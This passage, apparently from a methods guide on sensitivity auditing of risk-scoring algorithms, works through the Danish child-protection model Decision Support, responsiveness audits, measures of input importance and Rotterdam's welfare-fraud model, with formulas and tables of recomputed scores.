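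### Inputs that have to change together

Hansen and colleagues changed linked inputs together in their audit of the Danish model. The model has separate inputs for notifications in the last 90 days and the last 180 days, and a child cannot have two notifications in the shorter period but only one in the longer. They treated out-of-home placements in the past year and the past five years the same way. Whenever they marked a notification as concerning, for example, parental substance abuse, they also counted at least one notification.

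Linked inputs don't always move by the same amount, though. The safest approach is to change the underlying event and then recalculate every input that depends on it:

| Event | Notifications, last 90 days | Notifications, last 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| A new notification arrives | +1 | +1 |
| Staff find an unrecorded notification from 120 days ago | no change | +1 |
| A notification becomes more than 90 days old | −1 | no change |
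| A notification becomes more than 180 days old | no change | −1 |

Adding a notification tests one fact, even if it changes two inputs. The auditor should report the effect as that of the new notification and not divide it between the two counts.

Correlation is a looser connection. Education and income tend to rise together, but a person's income can fall while her education stays the same, so changing one alone is legitimate. Prakash and colleagues offer the option of drawing noise that follows the correlations in the data. In their experiment this produced larger shifts than independent noise (0.521 against 0.456 for the trees under raw noise), because a customer's bills from successive months moved in the same direction and their effects added up. Correlated noise makes impossible combinations rarer but does not exclude them, so logical links still need explicit rules. (Correlation causes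 further difficulties for variance-based methods, which vary all inputs at once.)

### Inputs that cannot change, or only in one direction

Some facts about a person are fixed. RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool, uses 20 static features, such as the age at which someone's criminal activity began, and 23 dynamic ones, such as level of education, according to *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026). Other facts, such as a person's age and the highest level of education they have completed, can only go up.

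Whether an auditor should change facts that a prisoner can't alter, such as age at first offence, depends on the purpose of the test. Changing them doesn't help an auditor find out what a prisoner could do to get a lower rating. But it makes sense to include them when testing whether a clerk's mistake could change the rating, because a clerk can mistype a fixed fact as easily as any other, and in either direction.

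Tests for discrimination are another exception. The Alan Turing Institute's *Sensitivity Analysis for Fairness* describes switching race, gender or age, or something correlated with them such as a name or postcode, and measuring how the prediction changes. The switch doesn't have to be a realistic change for the applicant, because its purpose is to show whether the model treats two otherwise identical files differently.

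### Responsiveness audits

In *Responsiveness Verification*, Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025) turn rules like these into a formal test. *Statistical Inference for Model Responsiveness Audits* describes this type of audit as a sensitivity analysis in which the auditor specifies which changes are allowed and what follows from them.

The auditor begins by writing down the limits of each input, the directions in which it can move and the rules that connect it to others. In the researchers' example for credit applicants, an extra year at the same address also makes the applicant a year older. A changed case is then

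*x*′ = *x* + *a* + *ε*

where *a* is a permitted change and *ε* contains its side effects, which may be random. Responsiveness is the probability that a changed case gets one of a set of target outputs:

*ρ*(*x*) = P(*f*(*x*′) is in the target set)

If the target set is every risk level except the current one, *ρ* is the chance that a randomly chosen permitted change flips this person's level. Unlike *ρ*, the flip rate describes the effect of one change on many people.

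The software estimates *ρ* by grouping linked inputs, proposing random changes for each group and discarding any that break a rule. It then submits the remaining cases to the classifier and counts how many reach the target. This requires only query access to the classifier.

The number of queries determines how much the auditor can claim. Suppose that none of *n* changed cases flips. If *ρ* were really *τ* or higher, the probability of seeing no flips would be at most (1 − *τ*)*ⁿ*. Requiring this to be below an error rate *α* gives

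*n* > ln *α* / ln(1 − *τ*)

With *α* at 5 percent, an auditor needs at least 29 queries to conclude that *ρ* is below 10 percent, and 299 to conclude that it is below 1 percent. Estimating *ρ* with a 95 percent confidence interval 10 percentage points wide takes 402 queries, and halving that width takes 1,574. These figures are for one person. Testing 500 people at the 1 percent threshold would take 149,500 queries, and the auditor would also have to correct for running so many tests, since the error rate applies to each person separately.

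Cheon and colleagues checked the method on German credit data, where they could compute the true values by listing every permitted change. With 30 queries per applicant, the estimates were off by 4.4 percentage points on average. The test detected 88 percent of unresponsive predictions and had a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent.

They then trained models to predict rearrest within three years, using records of 29,400 people released from prison in New York State. The permitted changes could reduce a person's prior arrests to as few as zero, adjust the other counts of past offences to match, and add participation in treatment or education programmes. Age, sex and time served stayed fixed. The researchers report that 17.3 percent of the people predicted to be rearrested would get the same prediction after any of these changes. They also count 5,084 people with fixed predictions, which is 17.3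 percent of everyone in the data, so the share among those predicted to be rearrested may be higher. When they let age at release or the record of drug abuse vary as well, most of the fixed predictions could change. The model relied more on those two inputs than on criminal history.

A change can be permitted because it is useful for the question, even if it is impossible in life, such as undoing past arrests. By default, all permitted changes are treated as equally likely, so a *ρ* of 20 percent means that a fifth of them reach the target, not that the person has a 20 percent chance of reaching it.

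The statistical guarantee covers the sampling but not the rules for changing the inputs, and a mistake in those rules can reverse the result. In an experiment on detecting automated Twitter accounts, no account flagged as a bot appeared able to escape detection by changing its behaviour under a simplified set of rules, but 57.1 percent could under the full rules. Cheon and colleagues recommend repeating the test with every plausible set of rules and treating a finding as firm only if it holds under all of them.

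*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) applies the same kind of estimate to one input at a time, including inputs that have links to others. This makes it a close relative of the one-at-a-time test, and the choice of change for each type of input is much the same in both:

| Type of input | Example | Suitable perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Measured amount well above zero | Monthly income | A fixed percentage or a fraction of a standard deviation |
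| Measured amount with an arbitrary zero | Temperature, standardised age | A fraction of a standard deviation, checked in the original units |
| Amount with a few very large values | Debt | A step in percentile rank or noise that adapts to local spread, with the change also reported in original units |
| Count | Prior arrests | One more or one fewer, never below zero |
| Yes/no item | Drug use in the past six months | A switch to the other answer |
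| Unordered category | Marital status | A switch to each other category in turn |
| Ordered category | Level of education | One level up or down |
| Input with a limit | Months worked in the past year | A step that stops at the limit, with a count of the cases it stopped |
| Input that moves in one direction | Age | That direction for real-life changes, both for recording errors |
| Fixed fact | Age at first arrest | A recording error only |
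| Protected characteristic | Race, sex | A switch, in a test for discrimination |
| Linked inputs | Notifications in the last 90 and 180 days | A change to the underlying event, followed by recalculation of every linked input |

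## Running the test one variable at a time: a worked example

Once the auditor has chosen the baseline cases and the size of each change, the test itself is mostly repetition:

1. Run the unchanged baseline case. Record its score, its risk level and its distance from the cut-offs on either side.
2. Choose one input. Note its possible values and any other inputs that have to change with it.
3. Change it by the first planned amount, leaving all unrelated inputs at their baseline values.
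4. Run the classifier again. Record the tested value, the new score and the new level, and mark any value that could not occur in a real case.
5. Restore the baseline. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other planned amount, in both directions.
6. Calculate how far the score moved each time, and find the smallest change that alters the level.
7. Do the same for the remaining inputs, then for the remaining baseline cases.
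8. Calculate the flip rate for each change, counting rises and falls separately.

The reset in step 5 is easy to forget in a spreadsheet, and without it the next result shows the combined effect of two changes.

### The Danish model

Decision Support suits a worked example because anyone can calculate its scores by hand. Researchers at Aarhus University and VIA University College built it to help social workers judge notifications of concern about children, which they must assess within 24 hours. The municipalities of Silkeborg and Hjørring piloted it on 208 cases between November 2018 and February 2019.

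Hansen and colleagues obtained the formula through a freedom of information request. The documents included the model's structure, coefficients and cut-offs, but not the training data or performance results. The project's lead researcher outlined the training steps by email but declined to share the code. This information was enough for a sensitivity test, but not for checking how well the model predicts.

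The developers trained the model on about 120,000 notifications from 2014 and 2015. The outcome was whether, within 180 days, the authorities received a severe notification about the child, started a preventive measure or placed the child outside the home. A method called post-Lasso selected nine inputs from about 300 candidates and then fitted an ordinary linear regression to them. The resulting score is

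*s* = 0.1175 + Σ *βᵢ* (*xᵢ* − *μᵢ*) / *σᵢ*

where *xᵢ* is the value of input *i*, *βᵢ* its coefficient, *μᵢ* its average in the data and *σᵢ* its standard deviation.

| Input | *β* | *μ* | *σ* | Effect of one more unit (*β*/*σ*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age in years | 0.0541 | 9.6308 | 4.8251 | 0.01121 |
| Notifications, past 90 days | 0.0122 | 0.4919 | 1.0474 | 0.01165 |
| Notifications, past 180 days | 0.0472 | 0.7724 | 1.4455 | 0.03265 |
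| Type 2 notification (crime by the child) | 0.0068 | 0.0130 | 0.1131 | 0.06012 |
| Type 7 notification (physical or sexual abuse) | 0.0212 | 0.0208 | 0.1428 | 0.14846 |
| Type 9 notification (substance abuse by a parent) | 0.0245 | 0.0616 | 0.2403 | 0.10196 |
| Interventions, past 180 days | 0.0116 | 0.0306 | 0.1790 | 0.06480 |
| Placements outside the home, past year | −0.0002 | 0.0251 | 0.1777 | −0.00113 |
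| Placements outside the home, past five years | 0.0094 | 0.0680 | 0.3364 | 0.02794 |

Nine cut-offs then sort the score into ten levels. A score exactly equal to a cut-off belongs to the lower level.

| Level | Highest score in the level | Width of the band | Same width in years of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0094122 | no lower limit | – |
| 2 | 0.0420653 | 0.0327 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 0.0649243 | 0.0229 | 2.0 |
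| 4 | 0.0878977 | 0.0230 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.1103221 | 0.0224 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 0.1312139 | 0.0209 | 1.9 |
| 7 | 0.1450047 | 0.0138 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 0.1863387 | 0.0413 | 3.7 |
| 9 | 0.2367061 | 0.0504 | 4.5 |
| 10 | no upper limit | – | – |

The developers chose the cut-offs so that a tenth of the model's predictions fell into each level. Level 10 therefore means that a score is among the highest tenth. It does not correspond to any particular probability of harm.

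*Mitigerende foranstaltninger* (2021), a paper from the developers' research centre at Aarhus, TrygFondens Børneforskningscenter, gives the same formula and cut-offs, except that one divisor is 1.0475 instead of 1.0474. This difference changes the score in the next example by less than 0.000001.

### A 12-year-old with one notification

One of the auditors' fictional profiles is a 12-year-old with a single ordinary notification, such as one about skipping school, from the past 90 days. Both notification counts are therefore 1, and every other input except age is zero.

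With all nine inputs at zero, the formula gives −0.0354. Adding the child's age and the two counts gives

*s* = −0.0354 + 12 × 0.01121 + 0.0116 + 0.0327 = 0.1434

which is level 7. Hansen and colleagues changed ages in whole years and notifications one at a time. The percentage rows below apply a set of fixed changes to their formula.

| Change | Score | Change in score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
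| None | 0.1434 | – | 7 |
| Age −20% (9.6) | 0.1165 | −18.8% | 6 |
| Age −10% (10.8) | 0.1300 | −9.4% | 6 |
| Age −5% (11.4) | 0.1367 | −4.7% | 7 |
| Age −1% (11.88) | 0.1421 | −0.9% | 7 |
| Age +1% (12.12) | 0.1448 | +0.9% | 7 |
| Age +5% (12.6) | 0.1501 | +4.7% | 8 |
| Age +10% (13.2) | 0.1569 | +9.4% | 8 |
| Age +20% (14.4) | 0.1703 | +18.8% | 8 |
| One fewer notification | 0.0991 | −30.9% | 5 |
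| One more notification, within 90 days | 0.1877 | +30.9% | 9 |
| One more notification, 91 to 180 days ago | 0.1761 | +22.8% | 8 |
| Notification is type 2 | 0.2035 | +41.9% | 9 |
| Notification is type 7 | 0.2919 | +103.5% | 10 |
| Notification is type 9 | 0.2454 | +71.1% | 10 |
| One intervention in the past 180 days | 0.2082 | +45.2% | 9 |
| One placement in the past year | 0.1702 | +18.7% | 8 |
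| One placement two years ago | 0.1714 | +19.5% | 8 |

Changing the child's age by 10 percent changes the score by 9.4 percent, an elasticity of 0.94. That is enough to raise the risk level if the child is older and lower it if the child is younger. A 5 percent change in age can only raise the level, because the score is near the top of its band. The score is 0.0016 below the next cut-off and would reach it if the child were 1.2 percent older, or about 52 days past the twelfth birthday.

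That calculation assumes the software accepts fractions of a year. The auditors list age as a whole number. If the software uses whole years, the level rises on the thirteenth birthday, when the score becomes 0.1546. An 11-year-old with the same record scores 0.1322 and is still at level 7, so the level doesn't fall to 6, as shown in the table, until the age is lowered to 10. An auditor who tests 10.8 gets level 7 if the software rounds it to 11 and level 6 if it drops the fraction, so the test record should include the rounding rule.

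Adding or removing one notification moves the child two risk levels. The elasticity for notifications is only 0.31, because going from one notification to two is a 100 percent change. An auditor who looked only at elasticities would conclude that notifications matter a third as much as age for this child, even though the smallest possible change in the count moves the risk level further than a 20 percent change in age does.

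The level can also fall without any new information in the file. When the notification becomes more than 90 days old, the score drops to 0.1318, which is still level 7. After 180 days, it drops to 0.0991, or level 5, if the child's age stays the same.

Every placement in the past year is also a placement in the past five years, so both coefficients apply to it. The past-year coefficient is negative and the five-year coefficient is positive, which the auditors call an inconsistency. Together the two effects add 0.0268, so no child gets a lower score for having had a placement. A recent placement adds 0.0011 less than an older one, which is the gap between the last two rows of the table.

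### Elasticity and margin for a linear score

These results follow from a short derivation that works for any linear score. Write the score in terms of the original inputs:

*s* = *b*₀ + Σ *bᵢxᵢ*

Here *bᵢ* = *βᵢ*/*σᵢ*, the last column of the table of inputs, and *b*₀ is the score with every input at zero, −0.0354. Changing input *i* by a fraction *q* changes its value by *qxᵢ* and the score by

Δ*s* = *bᵢxᵢq*

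Dividing the relative change in the score, Δ*s*/*s*, by *q* gives the elasticity:

*Eᵢ* = *bᵢxᵢ* / *s*

For the 12-year-old's age, the elasticity is 0.01121 × 12 / 0.1434 = 0.94. The effect of an extra year, *bᵢ*, is the same for every child, but the elasticity depends on the child's age and the other inputs. The elasticities of all the inputs sum to 1 − *b*₀/*s*, which provides a check on the arithmetic. For this child the sum is 1 + 0.0354/0.1434 = 1.25, which matches the total of the two elasticities found above, 0.94 + 0.31.

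In symbols, the margin is

*m* = min |*c* − *s*|

where *c* runs over all the cut-offs. To reach a given cut-off by changing input *i* alone, the input has to move by (*c* − *s*)/*bᵢ*. As a fraction of its current value, that is

*q* = (*c* − *s*) / (*bᵢxᵢ*)

The 12-year-old's score is 0.0016 below the next cut-off and 0.0122 above the previous one. Age would have to change by 1.2 percent to move the score up to the next cut-off, or by 9.1 percent to move it down to the previous one, so a 5 percent change flipped the level in only one direction.

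Elasticity has a further weakness as a measure for classifiers. If the developers added 1 to every score and every cut-off, each child would keep the same level, and every input change would still flip the same children. But the 12-year-old's score would become 1.1434, and the elasticity for age would fall from 0.94 to 0.12. The distances to the cut-offs would not change, so they are the safer basis for comparing cases.

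### A 17-year-old and a newborn

The auditors also tested a 17-year-old with no history, whose score is 0.1552 (level 8), with an elasticity for age of 1.23. Raising the age by 10 percent increases the score by about 12 percent, more than for the 12-year-old, but the level stays at 8. The score would have to rise by 0.0312 to reach the next cut-off, which would take a 16 percent increase in age.

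This doesn't show that the level is stable, because a 10 percent increase makes the child 18.7, which is too old for a child-protection case. A 10 percent decrease, to 15.3, gives 0.1361 and level 7. The lower cut-off is less than a year away, so a 16-year-old with no history is already at level 7. An auditor who tested only increases would have recorded no flip, based on an impossible age.

For a newborn with no history, a percentage change in age has no effect because the age is zero. The score is also negative, at −0.0354, and relative changes in a negative number don't meaningfully measure risk. At age one the score is still negative, at −0.0242. Making that child 10 percent older raises the score to −0.0231, yet the elasticity formula gives −0.46, as if age lowered the risk. At age three the score is so close to zero that the elasticity is about −19.

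For young children, the auditor has to report the change in the score itself. An extra year of age adds 0.0112 at any age, and an extra notification within 90 days adds 0.0443, nearly as much as four extra years.

### Why some levels are easier to leave

Level 9, the widest band with both an upper and a lower cut-off, is 3.7 times as wide as level 7, the narrowest. If scores were evenly spread within a band of width *w*, an increase of *d* would push a share *d*/*w* of its cases over the upper cut-off, or all of them if *d* were larger than *w*. An extra year of age adds the same amount to the score at levels 5, 7 and 9, but with evenly spread scores it would raise the level for 81 percent of children at level 7, 50 percent at level 5 and 22 percent at level 9.

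An extra notification within 90 days adds more than the width of every band except level 9, so it raises the level of every child at levels 2 to 8. Every child at level 6 moves straight to level 8 because level 7 is so narrow.

The levels have unequal widths because the decile rule puts a tenth of predictions into each one, so the cut-offs are close together where scores are dense and far apart where they are sparse. A small change is therefore most likely to move a child to another level when the child's score is in a narrow band. A social worker could not tell from the displayed levels that level 7 covers a third as much of the scale as level 8.

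The actual scores are not evenly spread, because most inputs are whole numbers and many children share the same values. A four-year-old with every other input at zero scores 0.0094106, which is 0.0000016 below the first cut-off. Children of 11 and 13 with the same record are equally close to two other cut-offs, probably because the cut-offs are themselves scores from the data. The published coefficients have only four decimal places, so rounding in the age coefficient alone could shift the four-year-old's score by 0.00006. For cases this close, an auditor needs the unrounded formula or a run on the original software to be sure of the baseline level.

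### What the audit found about age

Hansen and colleagues calculated levels for fictional children from 0 to 18. In the Crown Princess Mary Center's *CPH Tech Policy Brief #6*, two of the auditors describe the test as entering identical cases in which they changed only the age. Recomputing the levels from the formula gives the following ages at each level:

| Level | Ages with no notification counted | Ages with one notification counted |
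|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–4 | 0 |
| 2 | 5–6 | 1–2 |
| 3 | 7–8 | 3–5 |
| 4 | 9–11 | 6–7 |
| 5 | 12–13 | 8–9 |
| 6 | 14 | 10 |
| 7 | 15–16 | 11–12 |
| 8 | 17–18 | 13–15 |
| 9 | – | 16–18 |

Seven of the 18 birthdays up to adulthood raise the risk level of a child with no counted notifications, and eight raise the level of a child with one. The auditors pointed out that a 17-year-old with no notifications gets level 8, while a newborn with a notification about substance abuse by the parents gets level 6. They also noted that a one-year-old with a notification of physical or sexual abuse gets the same level as the 17-year-old, as does a one-year-old with four notifications.

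Some of these comparisons depend on whether the counts include the notification under assessment. The auditors included it, so their newborn has a 1 in both counts, but the model appears to leave it out. TrygFondens Børneforskningscenter labels the two inputs as earlier notifications. The average 90-day count in the data is 0.49, but it would be at least 1 if every record included its own notification. In the pilot, a two-year-old with a notification of suspected neglect got level 1. The formula gives a two-year-old that level only if both counts are zero, and gives level 2 if both are 1.

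Leaving out the current notification makes the age gap wider than the audit reported. The newborn falls from level 6 to level 4, and the one-year-old with the abuse notification falls from level 8 to level 6. The 17-year-old stays at level 8 but is now a teenager with a first, ordinary notification, since a teenager who had never been reported would not get a score. By the same reasoning, the 12-year-old in the worked example has one earlier notification and the current one.

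In the pilot, the social worker rated the two-year-old at 9 and kept that rating after seeing the model's 1. For a 16-year-old with a notification of a crime, the social worker gave a 4, then raised it to 8 after seeing the model's 10. Social workers changed their rating in 21 percent of cases after seeing the model's. According to the developers, social workers saw the model's rating only after they had finished working on the case, so it could not affect what happened to the child.

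The auditors attribute the heavy weight of age mainly to social services receiving more notifications about older children. In public Danish statistics, the rank correlation with age is 0.7 for the number of notifications and 0.97 for the number of placements. Younger children may be less able to tell anyone about abuse. The training data contained only children with at least one notification, and the auditors think adding children with none would have made age less important.

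This explanation is plausible but untested. The correlations concern totals, whereas the age coefficient depends on how often a notification about a child of a given age led to one of the three outcomes. The auditors did not have the data to calculate that rate. They found no support in the literature for the idea that age causes greater risk, but the one-at-a-time test cannot show whether it does, because it measures only how the formula responds to age.

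The model's linear form may also have contributed. Rosholm, Bodilsen and colleagues (2024) report in *Predictive risk modeling for child maltreatment detection and enhanced decision-making* that most removals of Danish children from home involve teenagers or take place shortly after birth. A linear term for age can't rise at both ends, so it gives newborns the lowest scores even though they are one of the two groups the authorities remove most.

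### The developers' later models

The developers had acknowledged the problem before the audit came out. In its 2021 paper, TrygFondens Børneforskningscenter described the pilot's levels as dependent on age and set out a replacement model for a second pilot. The new model used XGBoost, a form of boosted trees, with 126 inputs to predict whether the authorities would place a child outside the home within a year. Each year of age had its own cut-offs, so that a tenth of the children of every age would fall into each level.

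Because each age has its own cut-offs, changing the age in a sensitivity test alters both the score and the cut-offs that apply to it. An auditor therefore needs the cut-offs for both ages to find the new level. The paper includes only those for ten-year-olds, and the others are available on request.

The cut-offs for ten-year-olds are also much more unevenly spaced than in the pilot model. Level 2 covers predicted probabilities from 0.00624 to 0.00817, while level 9 covers 0.05952 to 0.10454, a band 23 times as wide. An increase of one percentage point would move every ten-year-old at level 2 to level 5. If probabilities were evenly spread within level 9, the same increase would move only 22 percent of the children there to a higher level.

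The second pilot never took place on real cases. TrygFondens Børneforskningscenter's *Notat om ændringer i projekt Underretninger i fokus* (2022) explains that independent legal experts had questioned its legality. The tool draws on the same set of facts for every notification, so it might bring in more information about some families than their case justifies. The project's law firm saw no need for changes, but as a precaution the developers decided to seek more legal clarity first. They did not expect to get it before a new children's act took effect.

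TrygFondens Børneforskningscenter's *Projektbeskrivelse for forskningsprojektet Underretninger i fokus* (2023) confirms that the developers planned to have social workers try the tool on fictional cases, with no trial on real cases before the project's end in late 2024. It also states that the level is now age-neutral, with 10 meaning the highest tenth of children of the same age.

The model that Rosholm and colleagues published in July 2024 predicts removal within four months. It divides the predictions for all ages together into tenths, and age is again the most influential input. The researchers recognise that this could bias the predictions towards teenagers and newborns. They repeated the analysis with "age-neutralized" predictions and report that their conclusions did not change. Those conclusions are about how well the model predicts, so they do not show how far a change in age would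 move an individual child's level.

Rosholm and colleagues had not tested this model on actual cases, and they note that Danish caseworkers do not currently use predictive risk models. In *Ethical Plateaus in Danish Child Protection Services*, Ratner and Schrøder count four Danish attempts to build such models for child protection, none of which was fully implemented.

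## Finding which variables dominate

After testing every input, an auditor will usually want to say which one matters most. Hansen and colleagues ranked the nine inputs of the Danish pilot model by the size of their coefficients, and age came first with 0.0541. Yet a report of physical or sexual abuse adds about 0.148 to a child's score, as much as 13 extra years of age. "Dominant" has several meanings, so different inputs can be dominant in the same formula, and an auditor who names one needs to say which meaning applies.

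### Five meanings of "dominant"

The **standardised weight** of an input is the change in score when the input rises by one standard deviation. The input with the largest standardised weight does most to spread people's scores apart across a caseload. In the Danish model, age has the largest weight and notifications in the past 180 days have the second largest (0.0472). An abuse report has a weight of only 0.0212 because 2.08 percent of the records have one, which makes its standard deviation small.

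This ranking depends on how the developers divided up the information. The notification counts for the past 90 and 180 days are separate inputs, although the 180-day count includes the 90-day count. If children's recent and older notifications were unrelated, the two counts would have a correlation of 0.72 and a joint standardised weight of 0.0567, which is larger than the weight for age.

**Elasticity** shows which input moves one person's score most for the same percentage change. For the 12-year-old in the worked example, the elasticity was 0.94 for age and 0.31 for notifications. For a two-year-old with four notifications in the past 90 days, it is 0.14 for age and 1.08 for notifications. An input with a value of zero always has an elasticity of zero, so an abuse report can never rank first for a child who has none.

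The **effect of a realistic switch** is the change in score when one fact about a person changes in a way that could really happen. This measure is useful for challenging a rating or checking how much a clerk's mistake could change it. An abuse report has the largest effect, followed by substance abuse by a parent (0.102), and a birthday has the smallest (0.011). The ranking depends on what the auditor counts as one switch, since the score differs by 0.191 between a newborn and a 17-year-old, which is more than the effect of any yes/no item.

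An auditor can also count how many risk levels across the caseload change when an input changes. If scores were evenly spread within each band, an extra year of age would raise the level of at least 37 percent of the children in the Danish data. Deleting every abuse report would change the level of at most 2.08 percent, because only that share of the children have one on record.

**Permutation importance** is the loss of accuracy when the auditor scrambles an input. The auditor shuffles one column of the data, so that each person gets someone else's age, for example. The auditor then scores everyone again and compares the predictions with what actually happened. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, define it for input *j* as

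*νⱼ* = (average error with *j* shuffled) − (average error with the original data)

*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) instead divides the model's error after scrambling an input by its original error. A ratio of 2 means scrambling doubles the error, and a ratio of 1 means the model's accuracy does not depend on the input.

Nobody outside the Danish project has the outcomes needed for this test, but in a linear model the inputs' importance can be compared using the coefficients alone. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou show in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) that, with standardised inputs, permutation importance is proportional to the square of the coefficient. Age is therefore 1.3 times as important as the 180-day count and 6.5 times as important as an abuse report. For other kinds of model the auditor needs the outcomes, and the results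 can differ sharply from those of the other four measures. For example, if a model predicts no better than chance, scrambling an input doesn't reduce its accuracy, even if everyone's score changes.

| Measure | What an auditor learns from it | First place in the Danish model |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised weight | Which input spreads scores most across the caseload | Age, or notifications if the two counts are combined |
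| Elasticity | Which input moves this person's score most per percent of change | Depends on the child |
| Effect of a realistic switch | Which single fact would move a person's score furthest | An abuse report |
| Level changes | Which input alters the displayed level for most people | Age, when compared with abuse reports |
| Permutation importance | Which input the model's accuracy depends on most | Age, if the auditor shuffles each count separately |

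### When rankings disagree

Software packages offer many more importance scores than these five, and the scores often conflict. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks in which the median rank correlation between methods was below 0.5, although practitioners widely treat them as interchangeable. The paper recommends first checking that two methods explain the same output, use the same baseline and have small enough approximation errors, because otherwise a disagreement between them reveals nothing about the model. *Null importance* (2026) advises choosing a method based on the scientific question, the data and which assumptions are credible.

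The ranking of variables can depend heavily on the method used to measure their influence. Fast Forward Labs' *FairML* (2017) describes a Python library that changes one input and removes its linear overlap with the others. On a model that imitates ratings from COMPAS, the American reoffending tool, the number of prior offences ranked first (0.361) and being African American second (0.235). Regression coefficients from the news organisation ProPublica had put being African American behind age, past recidivism and being Native American, but being Native American scored only 0.0005 in FairML. This is probably because a coefficient describes the effect of changing a variable for one person, while FairML averages over a caseload with few Native Americans.

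Neither ranking is a direct finding about COMPAS. One of the stand-in's inputs was whether the person reoffended in the following two years, which nobody could have known at the time of the rating.

Even a perfect ranking of a substitute model's inputs may not apply to the original, since equally accurate models can rely on different inputs. Fisher and colleagues therefore examine a class of models that predict COMPAS scores well and find the highest and lowest reliance on race and sex among them. They conclude that race, sex and their potential proxies are probably not the dominant factors in the score. This conclusion holds if at least one of the accurate models relies on those inputs as much as COMPAS does.

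Rankings also depend on chance, because each shuffle gives slightly different importance scores and two inputs with similar scores can swap places. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) shows the top five inputs for a census dataset changing between runs of standard methods, and proposes sampling until the top places are correct with a chosen probability. At a minimum, an auditor should repeat the shuffle many times and report close results as ties.

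### Scrambling can create impossible people

Shuffling one column breaks its relationship with the others. Borgonovo and colleagues mention shuffled datasets containing retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. In the Danish data, shuffling the 90-day count alone would give some children more notifications in 90 days than in 180. The model was not trained on such cases, so its errors on them reveal little about how it performs on real ones. Hooker and colleagues found that, for this reason, shuffling overstates the importance of correlated inputs in random forests and neural networks.

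The distortion can be extreme. Borgonovo and colleagues trained a linear regression with pairwise terms on 506 records of house prices around Boston. Shuffling a zoning variable raised the squared error by about 220, which made it the most important input. But the variance of the prices was only 84, so the model must have been predicting absurd prices for the shuffled records. When the researchers restricted the shuffling to plausible values, the increase fell to 0.72, and property tax and access to highways became the two most important inputs. A random forest trained on the same data was much less affected.

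The restricted shuffle first predicts each input from all the others. It then shuffles only the part that the prediction misses, after a transformation that keeps the new values within the range of the data. The auditor therefore measures only the information in each input that no other input contains. In a simulation with a known formula, two inputs with coefficients of 1 had an importance of 0.167 when they were unrelated. When their correlation was 0.9, their importance fell to 0.033, below that of an input with a coefficient of 0.5.

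A classifier with 20 overlapping inputs on language skills could therefore depend heavily on language even though each input scores close to zero. The auditor can avoid this by shuffling all 20 together, so that each person receives another person's complete set of language values.

### Curves for individuals and for averages

Every measure so far reduces an input to one number. A curve shows where in its range the input matters, and for whom. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, introduced the individual conditional expectation curve, which extends the one-at-a-time test to a whole series of values:

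1. Choose an input and a list of values to test, such as ages 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60.
2. Take one real case and run it at each of these values, with all other inputs at their baseline.
3. Plot the scores against the tested values and join the points. This is the person's curve.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the other cases.
5. At each tested value, average the scores of all the cases. The line through these averages is the partial dependence curve.

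For *N* cases, the partial dependence at value *v* is

PD(*v*) = (1/*N*) Σ *s*(*v*, *zᵢ*)

where *zᵢ* stands for all the other inputs of case *i*.

Suppose raising an input moves one person's score from 0.4 to 0.6 and another's from 0.6 to 0.4. The average stays at 0.5, so the partial dependence curve is flat and the input looks irrelevant, even though both people change risk level if the cut-off is 0.5.

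Goldstein and colleagues produced the same effect with 1,000 simulated cases. Each unit increase in one input lowered the outcome by 5 in about half the cases and raised it by 5 in the rest, depending on the sign of another input. When they trained boosted trees on the data, the partial dependence curve was almost flat, but the individual curves formed a clear cross. In the Boston data, the average curve for the age of homes declined slightly. The individual curves suggested that age raised predicted prices in districts where homes had more rooms and lowered them where homes had fewer.

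Individual curves often start at different heights, so their shapes are easier to compare after subtracting each curve's value at a common starting point. If the curves then coincide, the input has the same effect on everyone's score. This would happen with age in the Danish model, where every child's score rises by 0.0112 per year, so the average curve shows how age affects each child's score. It doesn't show when each child's risk level changes, because children with different records reach the cut-offs at different ages. An auditor can show these changes by drawing the cut-offs as horizontal lines across the original individual curves and counting how many curves cross each line.

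A curve, like a shuffle, can include combinations of values that could not occur in reality. Goldstein and colleagues mark each person's real value with a dot, so a reader can see how far the test has moved from it.

### Rotterdam's fraud model

Lighthouse Reports used much the same calculation on Rotterdam's model, which adds up 500 decision trees to turn 315 inputs into a fraud score between 0 and 1. The reporters had the city's training data on 12,707 people. To test gender, they made two copies of the data, set everyone to male in one and to female in the other, and scored both. They did this for every input. For inputs with many possible values, they tested only a few, such as 0, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 days at an address. They also found more than 130 rules linking inputs, and changed linked inputs together. For instance, when they changed a person's data to make them a parent, they also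 gave them at least one child.

The city investigated roughly the top tenth of scores, so the reporters counted anyone above that threshold as flagged.

| Input changed for everyone | Result |
|---|---|
| Age, in steps of 10 years | Average score ranged from 0.45 to 0.559, highest for the young |
| Gender | Average almost 0.02 higher as women, who were 1.25 times as likely to be flagged |
| Parenthood, with one child | Flagged 1.09 times as often as the overall rate |
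| All measures of Dutch proficiency | 2.22 times as likely to be flagged with poor Dutch as with strong Dutch |
| Dutch language requirement | More than 1.5 times as likely to be flagged if not passed as if passed 720 days ago |

Age was also the most important input in the city's own evaluation, with nearly three times the importance of the next. It had a strong effect on predictions for people under 27, but the training data included only 52 of them. A representative sample would have had about 880.

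Changing one input at a time also showed that a simple comparison of groups overstated the effect of being a parent and understated the effect of gender. Actual parents were flagged at 1.7 times the overall rate, but most of that excess came from other facts about them. Women's actual scores were only 0.01 higher on average, because other differences between the sexes offset part of the effect of gender.

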